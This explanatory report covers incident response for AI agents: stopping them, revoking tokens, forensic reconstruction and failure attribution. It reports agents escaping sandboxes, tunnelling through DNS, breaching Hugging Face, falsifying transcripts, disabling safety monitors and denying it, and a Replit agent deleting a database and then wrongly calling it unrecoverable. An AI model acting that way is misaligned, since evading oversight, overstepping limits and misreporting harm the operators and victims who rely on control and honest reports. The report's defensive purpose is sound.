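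OpenAI describes a monitor that it uses for long agent sessions. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, pauses the session when it finds signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, and alerts the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its research monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

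OpenAI's early response to its agents drew criticism. Jake Williams, a member of IANS's expert faculty, argued that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory, yet did not add monitoring to catch further exploits. He called this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit said the published details exposed many failures and missing controls.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This software covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations that led to the intrusion. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which is firmer than the "could have" in its technical report.

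The gap in monitoring explains why so much of the activity went unnoticed, but it only partly answers Williams. The responders already knew on 5 July that someone had taken control of Artifactory, yet OpenAI resumed the evaluations without the reasoning monitors.

In August, OpenAI set out a revised process with four main parts:

- **Severity-based triggers.** Attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security controls will each lead to escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. OpenAI was still developing the levels.
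- **Named decision rights.** The plan is to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures and approve a restart.
- **Alerts to staff.** The goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces worrying activity. The most severe alerts page them at any hour.
- **A rule for pausing.** If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

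The pausing rule is probably the most valuable of these because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff would have needed evidence that the run was harmless before letting it continue. But the two half-hour periods can run consecutively, so an agent could act for an hour between detection and the pause. The rule also depends on people. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page, and it described fully autonomous shutdown as an end goal.

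The first public test came on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the pausing rule allows.

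OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, the agent had reached an outside service but failed to get the information it wanted, and this was mistaken for a failure to reach the service at all.

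OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. September was a fairer test, in which the monitor did well and nearly all the delay came after detection.

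In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job receives an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

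CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's other processes may keep running, so a script that an agent had already started could continue without the model. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has ordered the stop. Control Room could help where an automatic stop fails, as in September, but not where staff are unsure whether to order a stop.

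### Why a message does not stop an agent

Huang describes how Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't take action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but it kept deleting messages until she terminated the process by hand.

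According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her original instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness often shortens or summarises the earlier part of a long session, which can remove a restriction given at the start. OpenAI found a related weakness in its models, which were worse at retaining instructions on long runs until it trained them to do better.

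The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why the later messages failed to stop them. Such a message can fail because the harness holds it until the current series of steps is complete, because the model reads it and continues with the task anyway, or because it never reaches any sub-agents. In every case the message is only more text for the model to interpret, so stopping the agent depends on the component that has already gone wrong.

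A stop control has to work whatever the model does. Ending the agent's process, cutting off its access to the model and rejecting its tool calls all do. A stop button or a typed "stop" can also work, if the harness carries out the command itself instead of passing it to the model. Users cannot tell from the screen whether it does. A company can find out by giving the agent a long, harmless task, pressing stop from a phone and checking the connected service's log for further calls.

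### The order of containment

Once someone has decided to stop an agent, the following order suits most cases:

1. **Halt the process from outside.** This comes first because a running agent may treat an obstacle as part of the task. In the September incident, a web proxy blocked the agent's direct request to the chatbot, and the agent then found the route through DNS. If responders cancel a token while the agent is still running, it may likewise look for another way in.
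2. **Cancel tokens and logins.** This includes exchanged tokens, the tokens used to renew others, and any keys the agent found or created. On 9 July, agents at OpenAI obtained Artifactory tokens that were valid for a year.
3. **Find sub-agents and scheduled jobs.** Responders should look for other running processes, timers, new accounts, email forwarding rules and plugins. In June, OpenAI's agents had created two administrator accounts in Artifactory and installed plugins that could run commands.
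4. **Block the affected tools.** If the payment service refuses refunds from every agent, it also stops copies that the team has not found yet.
5. **Save volatile evidence before restarting anything.** A restart can erase the contents of memory, temporary files, queued messages and the list of running processes.

A team with enough staff can carry out the first, second and fourth steps at the same time. If a vendor hosts the agent, the retailer may be unable to access the process and should begin with the tokens and tools it controls.

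The third step is easy to skip once the original agent has stopped. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can use many connected services. The agencies' October practices accordingly recommend pausing similar agents as well.

RockCyber would put the fourth step first and calls a rule applied at the tool call the fastest way to stop an agent. It cites a test in which attackers talked a model into harmful actions 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never under a restrictive one. A policy that refused everything would also score zero, so the result shows little about how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would allow. Blocking is fast, but only if someone has built the switch beforehand and the agent can't get around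 it, for example through a shell.

Halting an agent can leave work half finished. If the complaints agent stops after paying a refund but before closing the complaint, the next agent to open that complaint may pay the refund again. The team should list these unfinished tasks and settle them by hand before restarting anything.

### How many actions follow a cancelled login

An agent's access token can keep working after the login that produced it has ended, because many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked at the authorization server. The agent can therefore keep acting until the token expires, and the number of further actions it can take is its rate of actions multiplied by the time left.

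An agent that takes five actions a minute can take up to 5 × 60 = 300 more actions if its 60-minute token was issued just before the cancellation, or 5 × 5 = 25 with a five-minute token. If the cancellation falls at a random moment in the token's life, the average is half as many, about 150 and 12. If every action is a refund at the £500 limit, the retailer could lose up to £150,000 with the longer token and £12,500 with the shorter one.

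At the same speed, other delays from this section would have these effects:

| Cause of the delay | Time | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's maximum after a stop order | 35 seconds | About 3 |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 25 |
| OpenAI's limit for ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 150 |
| 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 300 |
| September incident, from acknowledgement to manual stop | About 2½ hours | About 750 |

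The time a team takes to decide to stop an agent adds to the time the agent's token stays valid. If the team takes half an hour and then cancels only the login behind a fresh 60-minute token, the agent could take 450 more actions.

Shorter-lived tokens have drawbacks, since the harness must renew them 12 times an hour instead of once, and every agent will stop within five minutes if the authorization server fails. They also help only if the team cancels the agent's right to renew them. For risky actions such as refunds, the payment service can instead check the token with the authorization server at every request. This adds a little time to each payment but nearly eliminates the delay between cancelling the agent's access and blocking these actions.

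### Stopping fast without losing evidence

Guidance conflicts on whether responders should first preserve evidence or stop the harm. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends making forensic copies before containment. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises responders to stop ongoing harm first. If copying a machine took 20 minutes, an agent working at five actions a minute could take another 100 actions before the copy was finished.

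The team can often avoid the choice by freezing the agent. An operating system can suspend a process without erasing its memory, and a cloud platform can usually disconnect a machine from the network while it keeps running. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July, when it took Artifactory offline but preserved its storage. If the team can't freeze the agent and it is doing irreversible damage, they should stop it and accept losing some evidence. The loss will be small if the harness has been continuously sending its trace to another system.

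Stopping an agent takes more care when it runs in a temporary environment, which may delete its files as soon as the run ends. The agencies recommend this kind of single-use infrastructure because it leaves an agent fewer places to hide something, but the shutdown procedure then has to copy the files out or suspend the deletion. Responders should also record the time of each step they take, so that investigators can later tell the responders' changes from the agent's.

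Restricting an agent is sometimes better than stopping it completely. The Isle of Man centre suggests limiting an agent that has misused its tools to read-only tools. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to withdraw one connection within minutes without taking down the whole application. In the refund case, the retailer could remove the complaints agent's access to payments and outgoing mail but let it keep sorting emails and drafting replies for staff to send.

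Read-only access suits cases where the harm comes from changes and the team knows every way the agent can make them. It is the wrong choice when reading is itself the harm, as with the non-public files on the Medicare portal. It is also risky if the agent can still make external requests, because a request can carry data out. The agent in September sent its questions to the chatbot inside DNS lookups, which normally only fetch an address.

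RockCyber warns that halting a whole chain of agents to contain one of them will disrupt far more legitimate work than a narrower measure. The benchmark it cites compared two permanent safeguards. Checking each action against the user's original request reduced task completion by 1.6 percentage points, while passing restrictions down the chain reduced it by up to 36.3 points. Neither figure measures the effect of an emergency stop, which may last half an hour. When the team does not yet know which agents are involved, a broad stop is usually the safer first move, and the team can narrow it as they learn more. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations unable to see the extent of an incident may suspend far more than necessary.

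### Published playbooks and whether anyone has tested them

Several organisations have published procedures that a company could adapt. They differ in their intended readers and in the incidents they leave out.

| Playbook | Intended users | Containment advice for agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security teams and AI developers | Disable tools and tighten authorisation | All six sample playbooks concern attacks |
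| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Organisations that use AI tools | Disable tools or make them read-only, require approvals, replace credentials | No step for finding sub-agents or scheduled jobs |
| Meghnagi and colleagues | Large companies | Prepare graduated measures for each system | Its definition of an incident requires an attack |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke credentials | Actions caused by prompt injection fall outside its central definition |

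The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is the most detailed on roles. In its sample division of work, an AI engineer takes the model offline and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. OpenAI lacked this kind of clarity in September. The framework also lists "rogue agentic AI" among its incident types, but its example is mild: an agent closes a curtain when a user says "thanks". Its sample playbooks cover poisoned data, planted instructions and stolen credentials, so a retailer whose agent had simply misread an email would have to write its own playbook.

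The agencies' practices give the strongest guidance on restarting agents. Before agents resume, the operator should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A retailer could use that advice even though the practices are written for AI developers.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion-based exercises every quarter and hands-on drills that measure response times. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has designed a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails. But none of the four playbooks appears to include results from an exercise or a real incident. NIST's work is at an early stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute plans to update its main incident response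 guidance for AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, and that further exercises could help it decide what to cover.

OpenAI's revised process is the exception, because a real incident tested it within a month of publication. A tabletop exercise might have shown that staff were unsure who should stop the run, but probably not that the automatic stop didn't work, since participants usually assume that controls work as intended. To find that out, a team has to trigger the stop on a running agent and count the actions that follow.

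## Reconstructing what the agent did and why

Once the agent has stopped, investigators can usually work out much of what it did from the records on its machine and in the systems it used. Explaining why it acted is harder, because the same records often fit several causes and the agent's own explanation may be false.

### Where an OpenClaw agent leaves evidence

The most detailed published procedure is for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or a rented server. It takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and can run commands, send email and control a web browser.

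The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed it on a Linux virtual machine and carried out a series of actions, from setup to conversations with the agent. After each action, they saved a copy of the whole disk and compared it with the previous copy to see which files had been created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out changes the operating system makes anyway and checked the remaining files against what they had asked the agent to do.

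Most of the evidence was in a hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. The runtime logs were in a folder for temporary files.

| Location | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Model, channels and permissions, now and earlier | What the agent could do |
| `workspace/` | Persona, user profile, skills and memory files | What the agent knew |
| `agents/{id}/sessions/` | Conversations, reasoning, tool calls and results | What the agent read, wrote and did |
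| `cron/` | Scheduled jobs and their run history | Actions with no recent request |
| `subagents/runs.json` | Tasks handed to sub-agents | Who started which sub-agent |
| `/tmp/openclaw/` | Runtime logs | A check on the transcripts |

The session transcripts are the richest source. Each tool call shares an ID with its result, so an investigator can match a command to its output. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so the text stays on the disk. The runtime logs also list tool calls, and a call that appears there but not in the transcript may mean somebody edited the transcript.

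Early in startup, OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so someone who restarts the agent on Wednesday to see whether it still misbehaves could erase Monday's log. Entries about sub-agents can also disappear, by default 60 minutes after OpenClaw creates them.

### The phases of an examination

Gruber and Hilgert divide the examination into five phases:

1. **Characterise the agent.** Investigators establish which model it used and which tools and permissions it had. The last configuration backup from before the incident gives an approximate answer for that time.
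2. **Reconstruct what it knew.** They examine its memory and the files that it loaded at the start of a session. If the agent edited these files itself, the transcript contains the edits, and investigators can use them to rebuild earlier versions.
3. **Trace its communication.** They establish who wrote to the agent, through which channel, and what the user could see. OpenClaw may hide reasoning and tool calls from the user that the transcript preserves.
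4. **Reconstruct its actions.** They build a timeline of tool calls, file changes and scheduled jobs, without yet trying to explain them.
5. **Link each action to its origin.** They work backwards from the action to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's earlier reasoning.

The second phase would have mattered most for the deleted emails. OpenClaw marks the places in a transcript where it has summarised earlier text to save space. A mark between the researcher's instruction to wait and the first deletion would support the explanation that the agent had lost the instruction.

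When an agent starts a sub-agent, the task appears in the sub-agent's transcript under the role "user", even though the parent agent wrote it. An investigator who reads only that transcript could conclude that a person ordered the sub-agent's actions.

In the fifth phase, investigators also judge how independently the agent acted. Gruber and Hilgert propose four classes, shown here with invented examples from the furniture retailer:

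| Class | Example | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directly instructed | Malik writes "refund £40 for the lamp", and the agent does so | A user's message that names the action |
| Derived from an ambiguous instruction | The agent refunds the sofa after "clear the overdue complaints" | A request that could cover the action but does not name it |
| Started by the agent | The agent sets up a nightly mailbox check that nobody wanted | No request that the action could serve |
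| Indeterminate | The agent pays a refund, but the transcript for that hour is missing | Gaps or conflicting records |

The classes are useful because they require investigators to state how much of an action the user requested. But the lack of a recent user message does not prove that the agent acted on its own initiative. A job that runs at 3am may be one that Malik requested in March, so investigators have to find out who created it. The scheme also has no obvious place for an instruction that an outsider planted in an email, so investigators should record that as a separate origin.

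### What the study could not recover

OpenClaw does not save the full text it gives the model for each decision. It may save a report on the system prompt, but the report did not persist reliably in the tests, and it lists tools by name without their full descriptions. The transcript records only edits the agent made through its tools, so it would not show a change Malik had made to a memory file herself. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct the model's input from several files, some of which may have changed since the decision.

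The written reasoning was incomplete as well. OpenClaw stores what the model's provider returns, and several providers return a summary of the reasoning with an encrypted copy of the full version. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, insightful and comprehensive, but only the provider can compare them with the full reasoning.

The researchers examined only data on the disk, so they did not test what could be recovered from memory or network traffic. They tested one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. File names and locations may therefore soon be out of date, but the order of the phases should carry over to other agents. The amount of evidence will vary, though. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with those of an earlier study, which recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of tool calls from AutoGen, Microsoft's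 framework for groups of agents.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had to do the same kind of work for a far larger incident, and at first it did not know whose agents it was studying. Its technical timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary Schneier reproduces. At one minute per action, an analyst would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to review them all.

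The most important evidence was a set of the agents' own logs. The agents had used another company's machine as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting the intrusion. The investigators matched these logs to shell commands and to submissions for the ExploitGym test. They then compared the actions with records from Hugging Face's own platform, particularly its API and the machines that process datasets. Actions that appeared in both sources had two independent records.

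The agents had encrypted much of the material. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decrypting it. A team that stopped there would have replaced too few passwords and keys.

Hugging Face gave most of this work to its own AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The estimate refers to the first analysis of the log, since the detailed timeline did not appear until 27 July, two weeks after the intrusion ended. The company's disclosure includes no error rate for the agents' work.

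The investigators had first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Because the company ran it on its own machines, the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

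Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident, which is sound advice for a company with Hugging Face's technical staff. A furniture retailer could more sensibly ask its security contractor which model the contractor uses and whether anyone has tried it on real attack logs. A retailer investigating a wrong refund would probably not trigger these filters, because its logs would contain nothing that looks like an attack.

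### The outside review by METR and Redwood Research

Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems but had little insight into their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had much better access to the agents' reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI set seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and cooperated, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the origin of the behaviour in training were out of scope.

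They had two main sources, a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. (A token is a piece of text, often a little shorter than a word.) Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

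The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided another 1,196, some of which were also in the first set, and the investigators substantially revised their report. To test how complete the new set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any team that receives evidence from the company it is investigating could use the same check.

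The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agent had also falsified what the transcript showed for some tool calls. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a skilful falsification.

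Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI, and are much more open than Hugging Face about how badly it sometimes worked. Their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that an agent in the incident had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

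Hugging Face's faster reconstruction may also contain such errors, though perhaps fewer, because its agents used a different model, had a narrower task, and had platform logs to check against. Still, a company that delegates log analysis to agents should have a person trace a random sample of the findings back to the raw records.

OpenAI did not pay for the review, but it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, apart from the removals marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication, but that report drew on their findings. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

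### Why one rerun proves little

Reconstructing events gives investigators a list of possible causes. The obvious way to choose among them is to give the agent the same input again and see whether it repeats the mistake.

Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically even when they held everything they could constant. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. They identify three reasons: the model generates text partly at random, the harness may assemble a slightly different input each time, and outside services may return different answers. Configuration files and folder layouts, which ordinary program code creates, stayed the same from run to run.

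Investigators can deal with this by running the agent many times with and without one change. Suppose the retailer's team restores the session to the moment before the agent chose an order number, connects it to a dummy payment service, and finds that the agent refunds the sofa in 9 of 50 runs. The team then removes the old exchange about the sofa from the email thread, and the agent refunds the lamp in all 50 runs. The old exchange very probably contributed to the mistake.

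A single rerun of the unchanged session would have had an 82% chance of going well, and five reruns would have had a 37% chance of all going well (0.82⁵). A few clean reruns therefore do not rule out a problem with the input.

The team could next restore the old exchange and replace "clear the overdue complaints" with an instruction to refund only the item in the latest email. If that also eliminated the wrong refunds, both the old exchange and the vague instruction would have been necessary for the mistake. Such tests show what makes the agent more likely to err, but they cannot prove what caused the error at 10:04 on Monday, because the agent would have handled the same input correctly in most runs.

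None of this is visible in the original trace. The sofa exchange came before the refund, but everything else the agent had read also came before it, so the order of events doesn't show what caused the refund. Comparing many traces helps only a little. The retailer might find that wrong refunds are more common after long email threads, but that could be because length confuses the agent or because long threads come from customers with several orders. To find out which, the team would have to shorten some threads, leave the orders unchanged and run the agent again.

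Reruns also require the original model, which investigators may not be able to use. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Doing so was a sensible containment measure, but it prevented the most direct test of why the agents acted as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

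### Experiments on finding the faulty step

Reruns are expensive, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the mistake by reading the log. They call this failure attribution, which here means identifying the agent and step that caused a failure, not the operator behind the agent.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When. The researchers collected logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents that had failed to answer difficult practical questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures. A step was decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed, and if several steps qualified, the experts chose the earliest.

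The experts spent 84 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers and sometimes disagreed before discussion. The "correct" answers are therefore judgements about what would have happened, which the experts agreed on through discussion and did not establish by reruns.

The researchers had a model judge each log by reading it all at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the agent is easier, partly because a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

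Later methods have higher reported scores. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters the log to give the judge less irrelevant detail. The filter improved all six methods it was combined with, and the best combination identified the agent in 72.3% of cases and the step in 50.0%.

Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same logs and define the faulty step the same way, and definitions vary. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the faulty step in the refund case would probably be the agent's choice of the sofa's order number, because correcting that choice would have prevented the error. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, it would be the payment, since the agent could still have noticed its mistake before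 then. Investigators need the earlier step to improve the agent and the later one to add a last check.

### Why high scores can mislead

A judge can score well without understanding the log. If the mistakes in a test are usually in the last step, a rule that always picks the last step will do well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes crediting a method only for how much it beats the best rule based on position alone.

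*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that such shortcuts are common in newer tests. In one group of 311 logs from an agent playing a text game, the test's creators had inserted one mistake into each log so that they would know the right answer. GPT-4.1 found the mistake in 58.8% of the logs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A simple program found it in every log, although it looked only at the words of each step and could not compare steps.

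An even easier clue was that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted mistake in 310 of the 311 logs, a side effect of how the creators had inserted it. Xu and Gao trained small models on these logs, and the models found at least 99.7% of the mistakes. When they added plausible reasoning after the mistake, the small models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. A company buying a log-analysis tool should therefore ask how the tool performs on real failures that its makers did not use in training.

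The difference between inserted and real mistakes is clearest in another test, AFTraj, where judges had to name the first faulty turn. The table gives the percentage of these turns that each method found.

| Method | Inserted mistakes (108) | Natural failures (55) | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program reading one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
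| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The trained classifier has the best overall score, but the general models did much better on natural failures, which are mostly what incident investigators deal with. The 54.5% figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way because there were only 55 natural failures. These also came mostly from different kinds of task than the inserted failures, which may explain part of the gap.

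The test was harder than an investigation in one respect. Judges saw the log one turn at a time and had to raise the alarm without knowing what came next, whereas an investigator has the whole log and already knows which action caused the harm. Stronger models than those tested might also do better. But none of these experiments appears to have included an agent that falsified its log, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

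At this level of accuracy, a model's answer is a reasonable place to start reading. A team could ask the model for the five most suspicious steps, check each against the raw records, and use reruns for those that still look important. The team should not report the model's first choice as the cause.

### When the agent gives a false account

An agent's answers about an incident can be wrong, even though asking it may seem the quickest way to learn why it acted. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

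The agent's claim that the data could not be restored was about the current state of a system, so Lemkin could check it. If he had believed the claim, he might have abandoned data that he could restore. Responders should check the backup system and the audit log to answer questions such as "can we recover this?" or "which files did you change?" They can use the agent's answer to decide where to look, but they should not stop investigating because of it.

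In October 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent had made a false statement about its own conduct. A user had asked the agent to adapt a program to match an existing example. In doing so, the agent removed a safety monitor from the program, and it did not mention this when it reported that it had finished. The user then asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, and the agent said it had not (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

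The agent might have lied, lost track of the earlier step or misunderstood the question. Simple ignorance seems unlikely, because Zorz reports that another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the agent passed the work to a sub-agent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and both then treated the weaker wording as permission to disable the monitor. Comparing the original restriction with the handover message is a much better way to find where the meaning changed than questioning the agent afterwards.

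OpenAI described a related case in the same report, in which an agent switched off safety alerts to staff, then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. That was true, but it left out what the researcher most needed to know. Checking each statement for accuracy would not have exposed the omission, so investigators also have to compare the agent's summary with the complete list of its actions.

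ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The company wants to find out whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade this kind of monitoring in particular. It plans to compare pairs of similar tasks, run agents repeatedly from the same point, and examine the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while producing text. The first two methods resemble the refund experiment. All three can help identify the cause without relying on the agent's own explanation.

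### What written reasoning can add

Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives later, because it was part of the original events and no investigator's question shaped it. It can also reveal beliefs that would be hard to infer from the model's actions alone.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent much effort on ways to falsify their transcripts. According to the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read, the agents wanted to fool the program that scored their test, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. A list of the agents' commands would not have revealed this motive, and from the outside their efforts would look like an attempt to hide from OpenAI's staff.

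The agents' written reasoning also suggested a different motive for the whole attack. Hugging Face, working mainly from the record of actions, inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. The outside review by Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents reached five datasets that appeared to hold test problems and solutions, which fits either explanation. The outside review is more convincing because the reviewers could read what the agents wrote as they planned the attack.

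When Xu and Gao removed the written reasoning from the text-game logs, GPT-4.1's accuracy in finding the mistake fell from 58.8% to 15.1%, and the other two judges' accuracy fell by similar amounts. Reasoning may help less in real incidents, because each mistake in the test was produced by adding an instruction at one step, and the reasoning at that step may have reflected the instruction unusually openly.

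A model's written reasoning does not reliably match what influenced it, and may change if the model expects someone to read it. At least one agent in the Hugging Face attack noted that its thoughts were not necessarily logged. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents gave a motive for tampering with transcripts, the stated motive was to deceive the scorer, never people. This evidence is useful, but it rests entirely on what the agents chose to write.

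Investigators can test a stated reason against other records. Suppose the complaints agent wrote, just before the refund, "The customer wants her money back for order 7731." This would suggest that the agent misread the thread. The team should check that order 7731 appeared in the text the agent had read, and search the same text for a planted instruction that the agent did not mention. The team can then rerun the agent without the old sofa exchange, and again without an unrelated paragraph of the same length. If the wrong refunds stop only in the first case, the experiment supports the stated reason. If they continue in both cases, the stated reason was probably wrong.

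## Finding an unknown agent's operator and notifying those affected

An organisation can examine its own agent's transcripts. If another organisation's agent caused the harm, the transcripts belong to that agent's operator. The victim may not know who the operator is, and the operator may not know that its agent harmed anyone.

### What the affected organisation can see

Suppose the furniture retailer finds that something logged in to 60 customers' accounts in its web shop overnight. For each request, the shop's log gives the time, the account, the page and a network address. It also gives the user-agent string, a short text meant to identify the software, but any program can send the same string as Chrome. The address probably belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers.

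The information that would identify the operator is spread over several parties:

| Party | What it can usually find out |
|---|---|
| The retailer | Which accounts the agent used, and from which address |
| The cloud company | Which customer was renting that machine at that time |
| The operator or the agent's vendor | Which session sent the request, and which model it ran |
| The user's organisation | Who gave the instruction, and what it said |

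A cloud company will rarely name its customer to a stranger without a court order, but it may forward a complaint and preserve its records. The retailer should first ask it to preserve the records, because some cloud companies delete them within weeks. The request should include the IP address, the port number (many users can share one address), the exact time and time zone, and a copy of the suspicious traffic.

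The search for an operator failed in different ways in the incidents of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from another company's machines, so tracing the address led to another victim. The agent in the UK test used Tor and invented accounts. On the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, outside researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the edit history. They found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published.

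### How an agent can identify itself

Engineers at the IETF are developing a method called Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent's operator sign the agent's web requests. It builds on an existing standard for signed requests and works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own website.
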